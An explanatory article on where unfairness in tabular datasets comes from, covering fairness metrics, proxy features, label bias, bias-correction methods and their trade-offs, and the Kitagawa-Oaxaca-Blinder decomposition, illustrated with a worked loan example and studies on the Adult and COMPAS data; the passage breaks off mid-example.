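# Explaining Where Unfairness in a Dataset Comes From: Feature-Level Models and Their Limits

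## Background: group gaps, protected attributes and proxy features

Algorithmic fairness is the part of statistics and machine learning that studies decisions that turn out worse for one group of people than for another. Staff or software at a bank, court or employer may make these decisions. The analyst usually works from a table with a row for each person and columns for their characteristics and outcomes. If women in the table have lower average incomes than men, or Black defendants have higher average risk scores than white defendants, the difference in averages is called a gap. An analyst who finds a gap can run an algorithm that shrinks it without working out how much each characteristic contributes. She can also begin by fitting a model simple enough to show those contributions. Such a feature-level model might attribute part of the gap to income, part to schooling and part to group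 membership itself.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the only other thing it records about each applicant is whether their income is high or low.

| Group | Income | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
| A | Low | 40 | 16 | 0.4 |
| B | High | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| B | Low | 80 | 16 | 0.2 |

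The lender approves 64 of the 100 applicants from A and 30 of the 100 from B, so the gap in approval rates is 0.34. Income contributes to the gap, because A has three times as many high earners as B and high earners are approved more often in both groups. But applicants from B are also approved less often than applicants from A with the same income, by 0.1 among high earners and 0.2 among low earners. Methods for splitting the 0.34 between income and group do not all give the same answer, even though every number in the table is known exactly.

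### Protected attributes and labels

The protected attribute here is group membership, a characteristic such as sex, race or nationality on the basis of which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Legislators decide which attributes the law protects, and they change the list over time. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covered only sex and marital status, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the federal consumer-finance regulator. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of consumer-credit rights.

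A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it can differ from the outcome the decision-maker cares about. If the lender wants software that imitates its loan officers, the label is approval. To predict who will repay, the lender would need a repayment column, which the table above lacks.

Much of the research in this field takes its real data from two public datasets. One is the Adult income data, which contain 48,842 rows, each apparently one person, with 14 attributes that include age, sex and race. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) established these details by tracing the file to its source, the US Census Bureau's 1994 Current Population Survey. In the version that Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker gave to a public repository in 1996, the label is whether the person's income exceeded 50,000 dollars (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022).

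COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The COMPAS dataset covers people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The news organisation ProPublica obtained their records for *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the data include scores, criminal histories and demographic details. The two-year file contains 7,214 defendants, and its label is whether a defendant was arrested again within two years.

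Both datasets are old, but researchers still use them. Among the studies reviewed in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), Adult appears in 48 and COMPAS in 30. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses both in its main experiments.

### Two ways to measure a gap

Write $G$ for the protected attribute, $Y$ for the label and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision or prediction, with $\hat{Y}=1$ meaning approval. The demographic parity difference is the gap in the rate of favourable decisions:

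$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

For the lender, this difference is 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. An analyst can also compute it on recorded labels, before anyone trains a model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 31% of men and 11% of women in the Adult dataset have incomes above the cut-off, a gap of 0.20.

Some people prefer to compare selection rates as a ratio. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) relates demographic parity to the US employment regulator's "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender's ratio is 0.30 / 0.64, or 0.47.

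Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal treatment. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This satisfies demographic parity, but the people hired carelessly then perform worse, and the company's hiring has given their group a bad track record.

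Equalised odds brings in the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), require the two groups to have equal rates of positive predictions among people with the same true outcome:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$ the formula compares true positive rates, and for $y=0$ false positive rates. The COMPAS scores fail on both. ProPublica treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received such a score. Among those whom police did arrest again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been rated low. (A "positive" prediction is bad news for the defendant here and good news for the loan applicant, a standing source of confusion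 in this literature.)

The loan table does not show who would have repaid, so it can't be used to check equalised odds. It can be used to compare approval rates among people who share some other characteristic, such as income. At equal income, the lender's gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, smaller than the overall gap of 0.34. This is reassuring only if income is a fair characteristic to hold equal. *Classification* gives the example of an employer who requires unnecessary qualifications because one group has fewer of them. Comparing only people with equal education would hide this discrimination.

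### Proxy features

Income in the loan table is a proxy feature because it carries information about a protected attribute without being one itself. Someone who saw only the income column and guessed group A for every high earner and group B for everyone else would be right for about 140 of the 200 applicants, compared with about 100 for random guessing.

The usual measure of how well features predict a group is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The lender's income column alone reaches 0.70. Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the remaining features and obtained 0.69 for race in COMPAS and 0.93 for sex in Adult.

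Deleting the protected column achieves little because a model that would have used the attribute can infer it from the remaining features. No single feature has to be a strong clue. For example, a whole browsing history can reveal a good deal about a person's sex even if each page reveals almost nothing. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives more familiar examples, including postcodes as proxies for race and words in a CV as proxies for gender. Deleting the proxies as well creates another problem, because some of them are relevant to the decision. Income, for example, affects whether a borrower can repay.

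US credit law now uses "proxy" in a narrower sense than statistics does. Under the CFPB rule, the credit act does not authorise liability for neutral practices merely because their effects are unequal, although the Supreme Court has accepted such claims under employment and housing statutes. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's note. Under the official comment, which the consumer-law group NCLC reproduces, the act still covers neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics", but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people on that basis. In the statistical sense, income in the loan table is a proxy regardless of the lender's intent.

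### How unfairness gets into a dataset

A dataset can be accurate in every cell and still contain a gap between groups, because the groups live in unequal circumstances. If group B has fewer high earners because its members went to worse schools, the income column correctly records the result of an earlier unfairness. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example, in which a disease is more common in one racial group because that group has had less access to care.

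**Mismeasured features.** The same fact may be recorded differently for different groups. Jones and Glocker describe clinics with inconsistent ultrasound referral policies, so that patients in one place are scanned at a later stage of disease than patients in another. The lender would have a similar problem if its income column counted salaries but missed casual earnings, and casual work were more common in B. Rows marked "low" would then include people with different real incomes.

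Datasets can also contain clerical errors. ProPublica matched risk scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a sample of 400. Its race column came from the sheriff's office, and a protected attribute can be measured as badly as any other variable. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) gives this as one objection to using COMPAS as a test case, drawing on earlier work by Bao and colleagues.

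The labels in a dataset can also be biased. COMPAS researchers want to know who committed another crime, but they only know who was arrested. Where police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, arrests do not match actual offending, and the mismatch is larger for some groups than for others. There is no reliable record of offending to correct it with. Data processing can distort labels too. Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to defendants without a new arrest but not to those with one, which left too many reoffenders in the data and inflated the recidivism rate.

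Even an accurate label depends on where its threshold is set. The 50,000-dollar cut-off in Adult was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Most women in the data are therefore labelled as below the cut-off, and an ordinary logistic regression classifies 92.7% of women correctly, compared with 85% of people overall. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with the original incomes and found that the size of the gaps between groups changed with the cut-off.

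A model trained on few examples from a group may learn that group's patterns badly. Many writers treat this as a leading cause of unfairness, and Ceccon and colleagues tested the belief on seven datasets. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data; in others they kept everyone but flipped some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They then trained ordinary models and measured the gap in true positive rates on unaltered data.

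On the Adult dataset, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Removing 80% of the women raised it only to 0.09, while removing all of them raised it to 0.21. Flipping a fifth of the women's favourable labels also raised it to 0.21, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.55. On COMPAS, neither removing records nor flipping labels produced a statistically significant change.

The proposed explanation for the contrast is proxy features. If other features reveal a person's sex, a model can in effect learn a separate rule for women, and false labels for women then damage only that rule. Where the proxies are weak, the model has to treat the groups more alike, and the damage spreads across everyone or disappears. Jones and Glocker found a similar pattern in medical images. They marked a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and found no significant loss of accuracy in datasets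 where a classifier identified the group with an AUC below 0.9. Both experiments measure only the effect of the added label errors. Any bias already in the test data remained there.

Thin sampling also makes a gap harder to explain, because a few decisions can change a group's approval rate substantially. Group B has only 20 high earners. Two more approvals among them would have raised their rate to 0.8, the same as group A's, and the lender would have appeared to treat high earners in both groups identically.

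### Correcting a gap and explaining it

Bias correction changes the data, the training or the outputs to shrink a chosen gap. Pre-processing alters the training data, for instance by relabelling borderline cases. In-training correction makes the fairness condition part of the fitting. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, write demographic parity or equalised odds as constraints on the model. Post-processing adjusts the outputs without changing the trained model, for instance by using a different approval threshold for each group.

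*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on bias mitigation methods. Of these, 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-training correction and 56 used post-processing, with 70 using more than one. The lender could close its gap by approving 34 more applicants from B, without looking at the income column.

An analyst may want to explain why the recorded outcomes in a dataset differ between groups, or why a trained model's predictions do. Jones and Glocker separate the two questions with a thought experiment about a model that makes no errors on its training data. Any bias that model shows came from the dataset. An imperfect model adds mistakes that may affect one group more than another, and explaining the training data will not account for them.

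The explaining model can also be the model that makes the predictions. A glass-box model is a predictive model that people can read directly, such as a linear model or a sum of one-feature curves. If a lender scores applicants with a linear model, the coefficients an analyst reads are the ones that set the scores. Fragkathoulas and colleagues note that glass-box models may be less accurate where the patterns are complicated.

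A surrogate model is a readable model fitted to imitate another system's decisions. ProPublica built one when it regressed COMPAS scores on race, age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, though the company behind COMPAS disputes that analysis. The coefficients in such a regression describe the surrogate, not the system it imitates. If the lender's approvals came from software that also used postcodes, a surrogate that used only income and group could still match the four approval rates in the loan table exactly, but it would attribute the postcode's effect to income or group.

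## Why explain a gap before correcting it

Explaining a gap takes work and does not by itself get more applicants from group B approved, whereas a correction takes effect at once. But the lender can bring its 0.34 gap to zero in different ways. It can approve 34 more people from B, reject 34 more from A, or approve 17 more from B and 17 fewer from A. These options would result in 128, 60 and 94 loans respectively, and the demographic parity difference would be zero in each case.

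Researchers who want to explain a gap before correcting it object that the correction doesn't depend on why the gap arose, and that it can reduce the gap to zero in a way nobody would approve of if they could see it.

### One gap, several remedies

Suppose the lender's loan officers distrust applicants from B and turn them down more often than applicants from A with the same income. The remedy is to judge B by A's standard, which means approving 16 of B's 20 high earners and 32 of its 80 low earners. B would then have 48 approvals, and the gap would shrink to 0.16.

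Now suppose people in B have more existing debt, and the officers ignore group but consider that debt, which the loan table leaves out. Retraining the officers would then achieve nothing. Someone would have to find out whether debts of that size lead to missed payments, and perhaps why people in B owe more.

An algorithm that closes the gap by approving more applicants from B adds 34 approvals in both cases. If the officers are distrustful, that is 16 more than B would gain if applicants with equal incomes were treated equally. The extra 16 may be justified, for example because B's incomes are low as a result of bad schools. But that is an argument about schooling, and the lender could close the gap without making it.

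Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, trace the habit of aiming for a zero gap to a style of political philosophy in which one imagines a perfectly just society and then tries to bring the real one closer to it. They object that equal gaps can have very different causes. In US higher education, Asian students are over-represented relative to white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are under-represented because of such a history. Both cases violate demographic parity, so an admissions office that simply enforced parity would treat them as the same problem. Fazelpour and Lipton prefer the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's approach, which is to start from a particular injustice and look for the mechanism that causes it and the people responsible for changing that mechanism.

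For gaps in a model's error rates, there is a formula that separates some of the causes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into three parts. Noise $N$ is the error that would remain even for the best possible predictor using the recorded features. Bias $B$ is systematic error, typically because the model is too simple for the pattern. (This is the statistician's "bias" and has nothing to do with prejudice.) Variance $V$ is error that comes from the accident of which people were in the training sample. With suitable weights on the terms, the gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is

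$$\Gamma = \left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

Each difference has its own remedy. A more flexible model reduces bias, more training examples reduce variance, and only new features reduce noise. If the noise differs between groups, a model using the existing features can equalise their errors only by adding bias or variance, which makes its predictions worse than they could be for at least one group. Most corrections do this. Chen, Johansson and Sontag think it reasonable only when the model is already close to the best possible and there are no more features to measure.

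One study used the Adult income data to measure how often a model wrongly placed high earners below the 50,000-dollar cut-off. The gap between men and women in this error rate fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. A developer who had corrected the model trained on 1,000 people would have given up accuracy to remove a gap that more data would have reduced. But the study's fitted curves implied that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 0.04 in this error rate and 0.08 in the false positive rate.

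They then looked for the jobs in which the errors were most unequal. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. This may be because "manager" covers jobs with very different salaries. If so, more specific job descriptions would help. They did the same for a model that predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. For cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests that a hospital should collect more data on these patients.

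Analysts using this method can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are defined relative to the best possible predictor, which nobody has. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) concludes that experimenters often cannot estimate either one directly. Collecting more data also does not always narrow a gap. In the Adult dataset, the gap hardly changed when Ceccon and colleagues removed most of the women. The method also assumes the labels are correct, so it cannot detect a gap that comes from biased arrests or biased loan officers.

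### Parity by way of hair length

American employment law restricts treating people differently because of their group, as well as some seemingly neutral practices that have unequal effects. Some developers try to satisfy both rules with an algorithm that uses the protected attribute during training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but produces a model that does not take the attribute as an input. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley call this a disparate learning process and show how it can go wrong.

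In the loan table, group A has more high earners than group B. If a rule uses only income and approves high earners more often, it will also approve A more often. With income as the only input, approval rates can be equal only if the rule ignores income. With more columns, the algorithm could search for another characteristic that happened to be more common in B.

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates, each with a hair length and some years of work experience. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women had longer hair. Past hiring in the simulation depended only on experience, and a candidate with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. A model trained on these records without correction therefore based its predictions on experience and recommended far more men.

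They then applied a published correction of this type. It brought the women's hiring rate to 105% of the men's, but it did so by giving weight to hair length. Several women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the company would have hired under its old practice, were rejected because their hair was short. Several long-haired men with too little experience got jobs.

Hair length would rarely appear in a hiring file, so Lipton and colleagues also used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate. To create a bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The remaining features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). Even so, in the half of the data held out for testing, the correction turned 43 admissions into rejections,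 including those of five women.

One of the clues was the applicant's field of interest. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the correction therefore favoured people applying to fields that women already chose, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those applying to male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman applying to study machine learning could lose her place because of a measure meant to help women.

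The alternative is to use group membership openly, with a different cut-off score for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that a group-blind model is never more accurate than this if both accept the same share of each group. Once the number of women to accept is fixed, the most accurate choice is to take the women with the highest probability of a positive label, and likewise for men. Group-specific cut-offs do this. A group-blind model can at best pick the same people, and wherever it picks someone else, it replaces a candidate with one who is less likely to have a positive label.

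The admissions data supported this. Before correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The group-blind correction could raise this to at most 77.6%. Thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to close to 100% with a loss of less than one per cent of accuracy.

The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows everyone's true probability, but in practice she has to estimate it. It also measures accuracy against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, as they were by design in the admissions test, the most accurate rule is not necessarily the fairest.

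### Who gains and who loses

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight correction methods to 32 prediction tasks with one protected attribute each, running each method 20 times per task. The rate at which the disadvantaged group received the favourable prediction rose significantly in 64% of the 256 method-task combinations and fell significantly in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell significantly in 52% and rose significantly in 7%.

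So on tables of this kind, corrections usually help the people they are meant to help, and usually leave the other group worse off. The average changes were modest. Reweighting the training data, one of the most common methods, raised the disadvantaged group's favourable rate from 0.35 to 0.39 and lowered the advantaged group's from 0.49 to 0.45. Results for image classifiers had been worse. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that corrections made predictions worse for every group, and narrowed the gap only because the best-off group lost most.

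Averages across tasks hide how differently correction methods behave. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, ran seven corrections on five datasets. In Adult, where 23.9% of people have high incomes, one corrected model predicted a high income for 39.3% of people and another for 0.5%. The second had a nearly perfect demographic parity difference of 0.005 because it predicted a high income for almost nobody.

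That method, which rewrites the features to hide group membership, also scrambled the order of people within each group. Goethals and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.002 among women and 0.034 among men. Other methods kept more of the original order, but every method that changed the data or the training reordered people to some extent. A woman who dropped below other women lost her place for reasons unrelated to the gap between women and men.

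Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, asked whether equally good corrections change the same people's outcomes. They tuned several methods to reach similar accuracy and similar fairness on five datasets, and listed everyone whose prediction each method had changed. The people on every list made up less than 9% of the people on any list. This is a strict test, since one eccentric method is enough to bring the figure down. A second test is harder to dismiss: they trained each method ten times on the same task and checked whether it changed the same people each time. These are the results for Adult, with demographic parity as the goal:

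| Correction | Predictions changed in an average run | Predictions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the least certain predictions | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Separate threshold for each group | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Train against a model that guesses the group | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Rewrite the features to hide the group | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Fairness constraint in training (Agarwal and colleagues) | 18.9% | 0.06% |

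With the last method, almost nobody's outcome changed in the same way in every run. A rejected applicant who asked why would have to be told that she might have been accepted in another run of the same program. The two methods at the top of the table, which only adjust an existing model's outputs, were far more stable.

An analyst can also fit a readable model to the effects of a correction. In *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023) trained decision trees to describe who is worse off after bias mitigation. In an artificial recruitment dataset, one rule picked out men with no foreign language and a university grade above 68.5 who did not swim and had not applied to a particular company. An employer could at least debate a rule like this, but the trees were often wrong about who was worse off.

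The numbers that Nizhnichenkov and colleagues report do not support their further claim that every correction harmed a sizeable group of people "solely on account of mitigation efforts". They counted a person as harmed if the true label was favourable and the corrected prediction was not, without checking what the original model had predicted. The count therefore includes people whom the original model had already wrongly rejected and whose outcome the correction did not change.

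### The case for correcting anyway

Explaining a gap is still no substitute for correcting it. An applicant from B who was wrongly refused a loan gains nothing from a chart of the reasons. Chen, Li and colleagues saw the disadvantaged group gain in 64% of cases. Those gains are real, and the developers got them without knowing where the gap came from. The advantaged group's losses may also be partly avoidable. When the researchers applied the best of their eight methods to the disadvantaged group alone, that group gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone.

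Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, want researchers to work out how training produces a model's behaviour, and they describe fairness work without such a theory as trial and error. One of their examples is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model. Biderman and colleagues accept, though, that people who run systems already in use often cannot wait for a deeper understanding, and that short-term fixes are often necessary. Reaching that understanding would also take much longer than building a feature-level model of one dataset.

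Correction can also be transparent. If the lender scored applicants from 0 to 100 and approved group A at 60 and group B at 50, a regulator could see the whole policy in one line and debate the ten-point difference. Lipton and colleagues recommend separate thresholds partly for this reason. The drawback is that these thresholds use the protected attribute openly, and it is disputed whether the law allows decision-makers to do that.

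Thresholds have another limitation that makes an explanation necessary again. They move a whole group up or down without changing the order within it. Goethals and colleagues prove that this is enough exactly when the bias has not changed that order. If every woman's score is 10% too low, a threshold 10% lower for women corrects the bias, and nothing more elaborate is needed.

But suppose the lender's income column misses casual earnings. Applicants from B who live on casual work then rank below salaried applicants from B who earn less. A lower threshold for B would admit more people from B, but it wouldn't correct that ranking. The lender has to know something about where the gap came from to judge whether changing thresholds is enough. One way to find out is to trace the gap to particular records or subgroups, which a later section covers.

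The hardest objection to answer is that explaining a gap does not settle whether it is unfair. If a feature-level model attributes half of the lender's gap to income, someone still has to decide whether income is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan. If B's incomes are low because employers discriminate, some people will say that the lender is only measuring ability to repay, and others that it is passing the discrimination on. Fazelpour and Lipton want causes investigated, but they accept that building a causal account requires many value judgements, such as what to include and how to define race. They add that even a correct account of how sex affects hiring through education would not show how much of the effect an employer ought to put right.

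This is a good reason to distrust an analyst who presents the "explained" part of a gap as fair. It is a weaker reason to skip the explanation, because choosing to equalise approval rates is also a value judgement, and one that is easier to overlook. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring firm Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. They still think such measures are useful as warnings of where to start looking.

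### The European data rule

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. The article does not prescribe a fairness measure or a method of explanation, so a provider could comply without fitting a feature-level model.

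The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review notes that these systems include credit assessment, so a European version of the lender would have until then. For high-risk systems built into other products, Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the date as 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes an extended legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A lender needs such data because it must know which group each applicant belongs to before it can measure or explain a gap between groups.

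## Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

Demographers and economists were explaining group gaps decades before algorithmic fairness became a field. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting a difference between two rates, and in 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version for wages. The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition divides a gap into an explained part, which comes from the groups having different characteristics, and an unexplained part, which is the difference that remains between people with the same characteristics.

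### The calculation

The analyst fits a separate regression for each group, predicting the outcome from the features. She chooses one group as the reference and applies its regression to the other group's members. The average of these predictions is the counterfactual mean, which is the average outcome the second group would have if its members kept their own features but had the outcomes predicted for reference-group members with those features. The explained part of the gap is the reference group's average outcome minus the counterfactual mean, and the unexplained part is the counterfactual mean minus the second group's actual average outcome.

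In the loan example, income has only two values, so each regression reproduces a group's two approval rates. With A as the reference, applying A's rates to B's 20 high earners and 80 low earners gives a counterfactual mean of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. A's actual approval rate is 0.64, so income explains 0.64 − 0.48 = 0.16 of the gap. B's actual rate is 0.30, which leaves 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18 unexplained.

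If B is the reference, the analyst applies B's rates to A's applicants instead, and both parts change:

| Reference | Counterfactual mean | Explained by income | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's approval rates | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B's approval rates | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

In general, let $m_A(x)$ be the average outcome of people in A with features $x$, and let $E_B$ mean an average over the members of B. With A as the reference,

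$$E_A[Y]-E_B[Y] = \underbrace{E_A[m_A(X)]-E_B[m_A(X)]}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{E_B[m_A(X)-m_B(X)]}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

With B as the reference, $m_B$ replaces $m_A$ in the explained part, and the unexplained part becomes an average over A's members. If the regressions are linear, with intercepts $\alpha$, slopes $\beta$ and average features $\mu$, the two versions are

$$\underbrace{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top\beta_A}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+\mu_B^\top(\beta_A-\beta_B)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

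$$\underbrace{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top\beta_B}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+\mu_A^\top(\beta_A-\beta_B)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

The share of high earners differs by 0.4 between the groups. A high income raises the chance of approval by 0.4 in A and by 0.5 in B, so the explained part of the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 using A's income effect, or 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 using B's.

Kitagawa used tables of rates, while Oaxaca and Blinder used regressions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that the two methods give nearly the same results if the regression has a separate indicator for every cell of the table. With several features and no such indicators, the analyst also relies on the regression having the right functional form.

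### One feature at a time

With several features, the explained part of a linear decomposition is a sum with one term per feature. Feature $j$ contributes $\beta_{A,j}(\mu_{A,j}-\mu_{B,j})$ when A is the reference. If the lender also recorded debt, the analyst could report how much of the gap comes from income and how much from debt.

The unexplained part also has one term per feature, $\mu_{B,j}(\beta_{A,j}-\beta_{B,j})$, plus the difference in intercepts. These terms are much less trustworthy because they depend on where each feature's zero is set. If the analyst codes high income as 1 and low income as 0, the intercepts contribute 0.20 to the lender's unexplained part and income contributes −0.02. If she codes low income as 1 instead, the intercepts contribute 0.10 and income contributes 0.08. The unexplained total is 0.18 and the explained part is 0.16 under either coding.

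### Choosing the reference

Using A's rates as the reference treats A's experience as normal and B's as a departure from it. The lender now makes 94 loans. It would make 112 if it applied A's rates to everybody, and 80 if it applied B's.

In 1988, the economist David Neumark proposed a pooled reference, which uses approval rates calculated from both groups together. The lender approves 62 of its 80 high earners and 32 of its 120 low earners, and applying those two rates to everyone keeps the total at 94 approvals. Income then explains 0.203 of the gap, and the unexplained part is 0.137, smaller than with either group as the reference.

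Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the main proposals are all mixtures of the two groups' patterns:

$$m_{\text{ref}}(x) = w(x)\,m_A(x) + (1-w(x))\,m_B(x)$$

Setting $w$ to 1 or 0 uses one of the two groups as the reference. Other economists have proposed setting it to one half, or to A's share of the whole population. In the lender example, both choices give 0.18 explained and 0.16 unexplained, which is the average of the two rows in the table above. The Shapley method, covered in a later section, would also average these rows. In Neumark's version, $w(x)$ is A's share among people with features $x$.

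Neumark's pooled reference has a weakness similar to the problem in the hair-length experiment. Suppose the lender records hair length, which has no bearing on loans but reveals an applicant's group almost perfectly. Nearly everyone with long hair is in one group, so the pooled pattern for long-haired people is essentially that group's own pattern, and the unexplained part shrinks towards zero. If either group were the reference instead, adding hair length would in principle not change the split. Flachaire and Picard recommend that anyone using the pooled reference also report how well the features separate the groups.

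Some researchers think the choice of reference needs a theory of what would happen without discrimination. Neumark proposed one for wages. Using men's wages as the reference assumes that employers only underpay women, while using women's wages assumes that employers only overpay men. Neumark's own reference allows for both, but with many features it divides the labour market into tiny markets and assumes that workers cannot move between them.

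### When the references point in opposite directions

A difference between 0.16 and 0.20 would rarely change anyone's mind, but the choice of reference can also reverse the conclusion. If the lender had approved all 20 of B's high earners, the unexplained part would be 0.12 with A's rates as the reference, which suggests that the lender treats B worse. With B's rates it would be −0.04, which suggests the opposite. In this case, B's high earners do better than A's, and B's low earners do worse. Both figures average these two differences, but the first averages over B's applicants, who mostly have low incomes, and the second over A's, who mostly have high incomes.

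Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested how often this happens with real data. They decomposed the difference in hospital deaths between men and women among 3,429 intensive-care patients, using age, type of intensive-care unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output as features. They repeated the analysis on 139 subsets, such as patients in one age band or a random half of the cohort, with five kinds of model, including TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained to make predictions from tables.

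They counted a reversal if the explained or the unexplained part changed sign with the reference group:

| Model | Subsets with a reversal (of 139) | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

"Significant" here requires only one of the two opposing estimates to differ from zero. The subsets also overlap, and 100 of them are random samples of the same patients. The table is good evidence that reversals happen, but at best a rough guide to how often to expect them.

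One of the two significant cases for linear regression was a group of 816 patients with moderately raised heart rates. Men's death rate was 0.035 higher than women's. With women as the reference, the explained part was 0.021, so a doctor might conclude that the men arrived in worse condition. With men as the reference, it was −0.007, so a doctor might conclude from the same measurements that the men arrived in about the same or slightly better condition. Of these two estimates, only the first was clearly different from zero. The 0.035 gap had a standard error of 0.023, so it was not clearly different from zero either.

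Differences in age and temperature account for most of the reversal from 0.021 to −0.007. The men were on average 3.9 years older. In the women's regression each year of age raised the risk of death by 0.0039, so the age difference contributed 0.015 to the explained part. In the men's regression the coefficient for age was zero to four decimal places, so age contributed nothing. The men also had slightly higher temperatures, and higher temperatures were associated with more deaths in the women's regression and fewer in the men's. It is hard to believe that age has no effect on men's risk of death in intensive care, so this reversal may be due in large part to a small sample or missing features.

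Reversals do not need either of these, however. Quintero and colleagues constructed an example with no sampling error, in which blood pressure depends on body mass index (BMI) along a straight line in each group:

- Group H has an average BMI of 25, and its blood pressure is 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI.
- Group K has an average BMI of 27, and its blood pressure is 100 + 1.4 × BMI.

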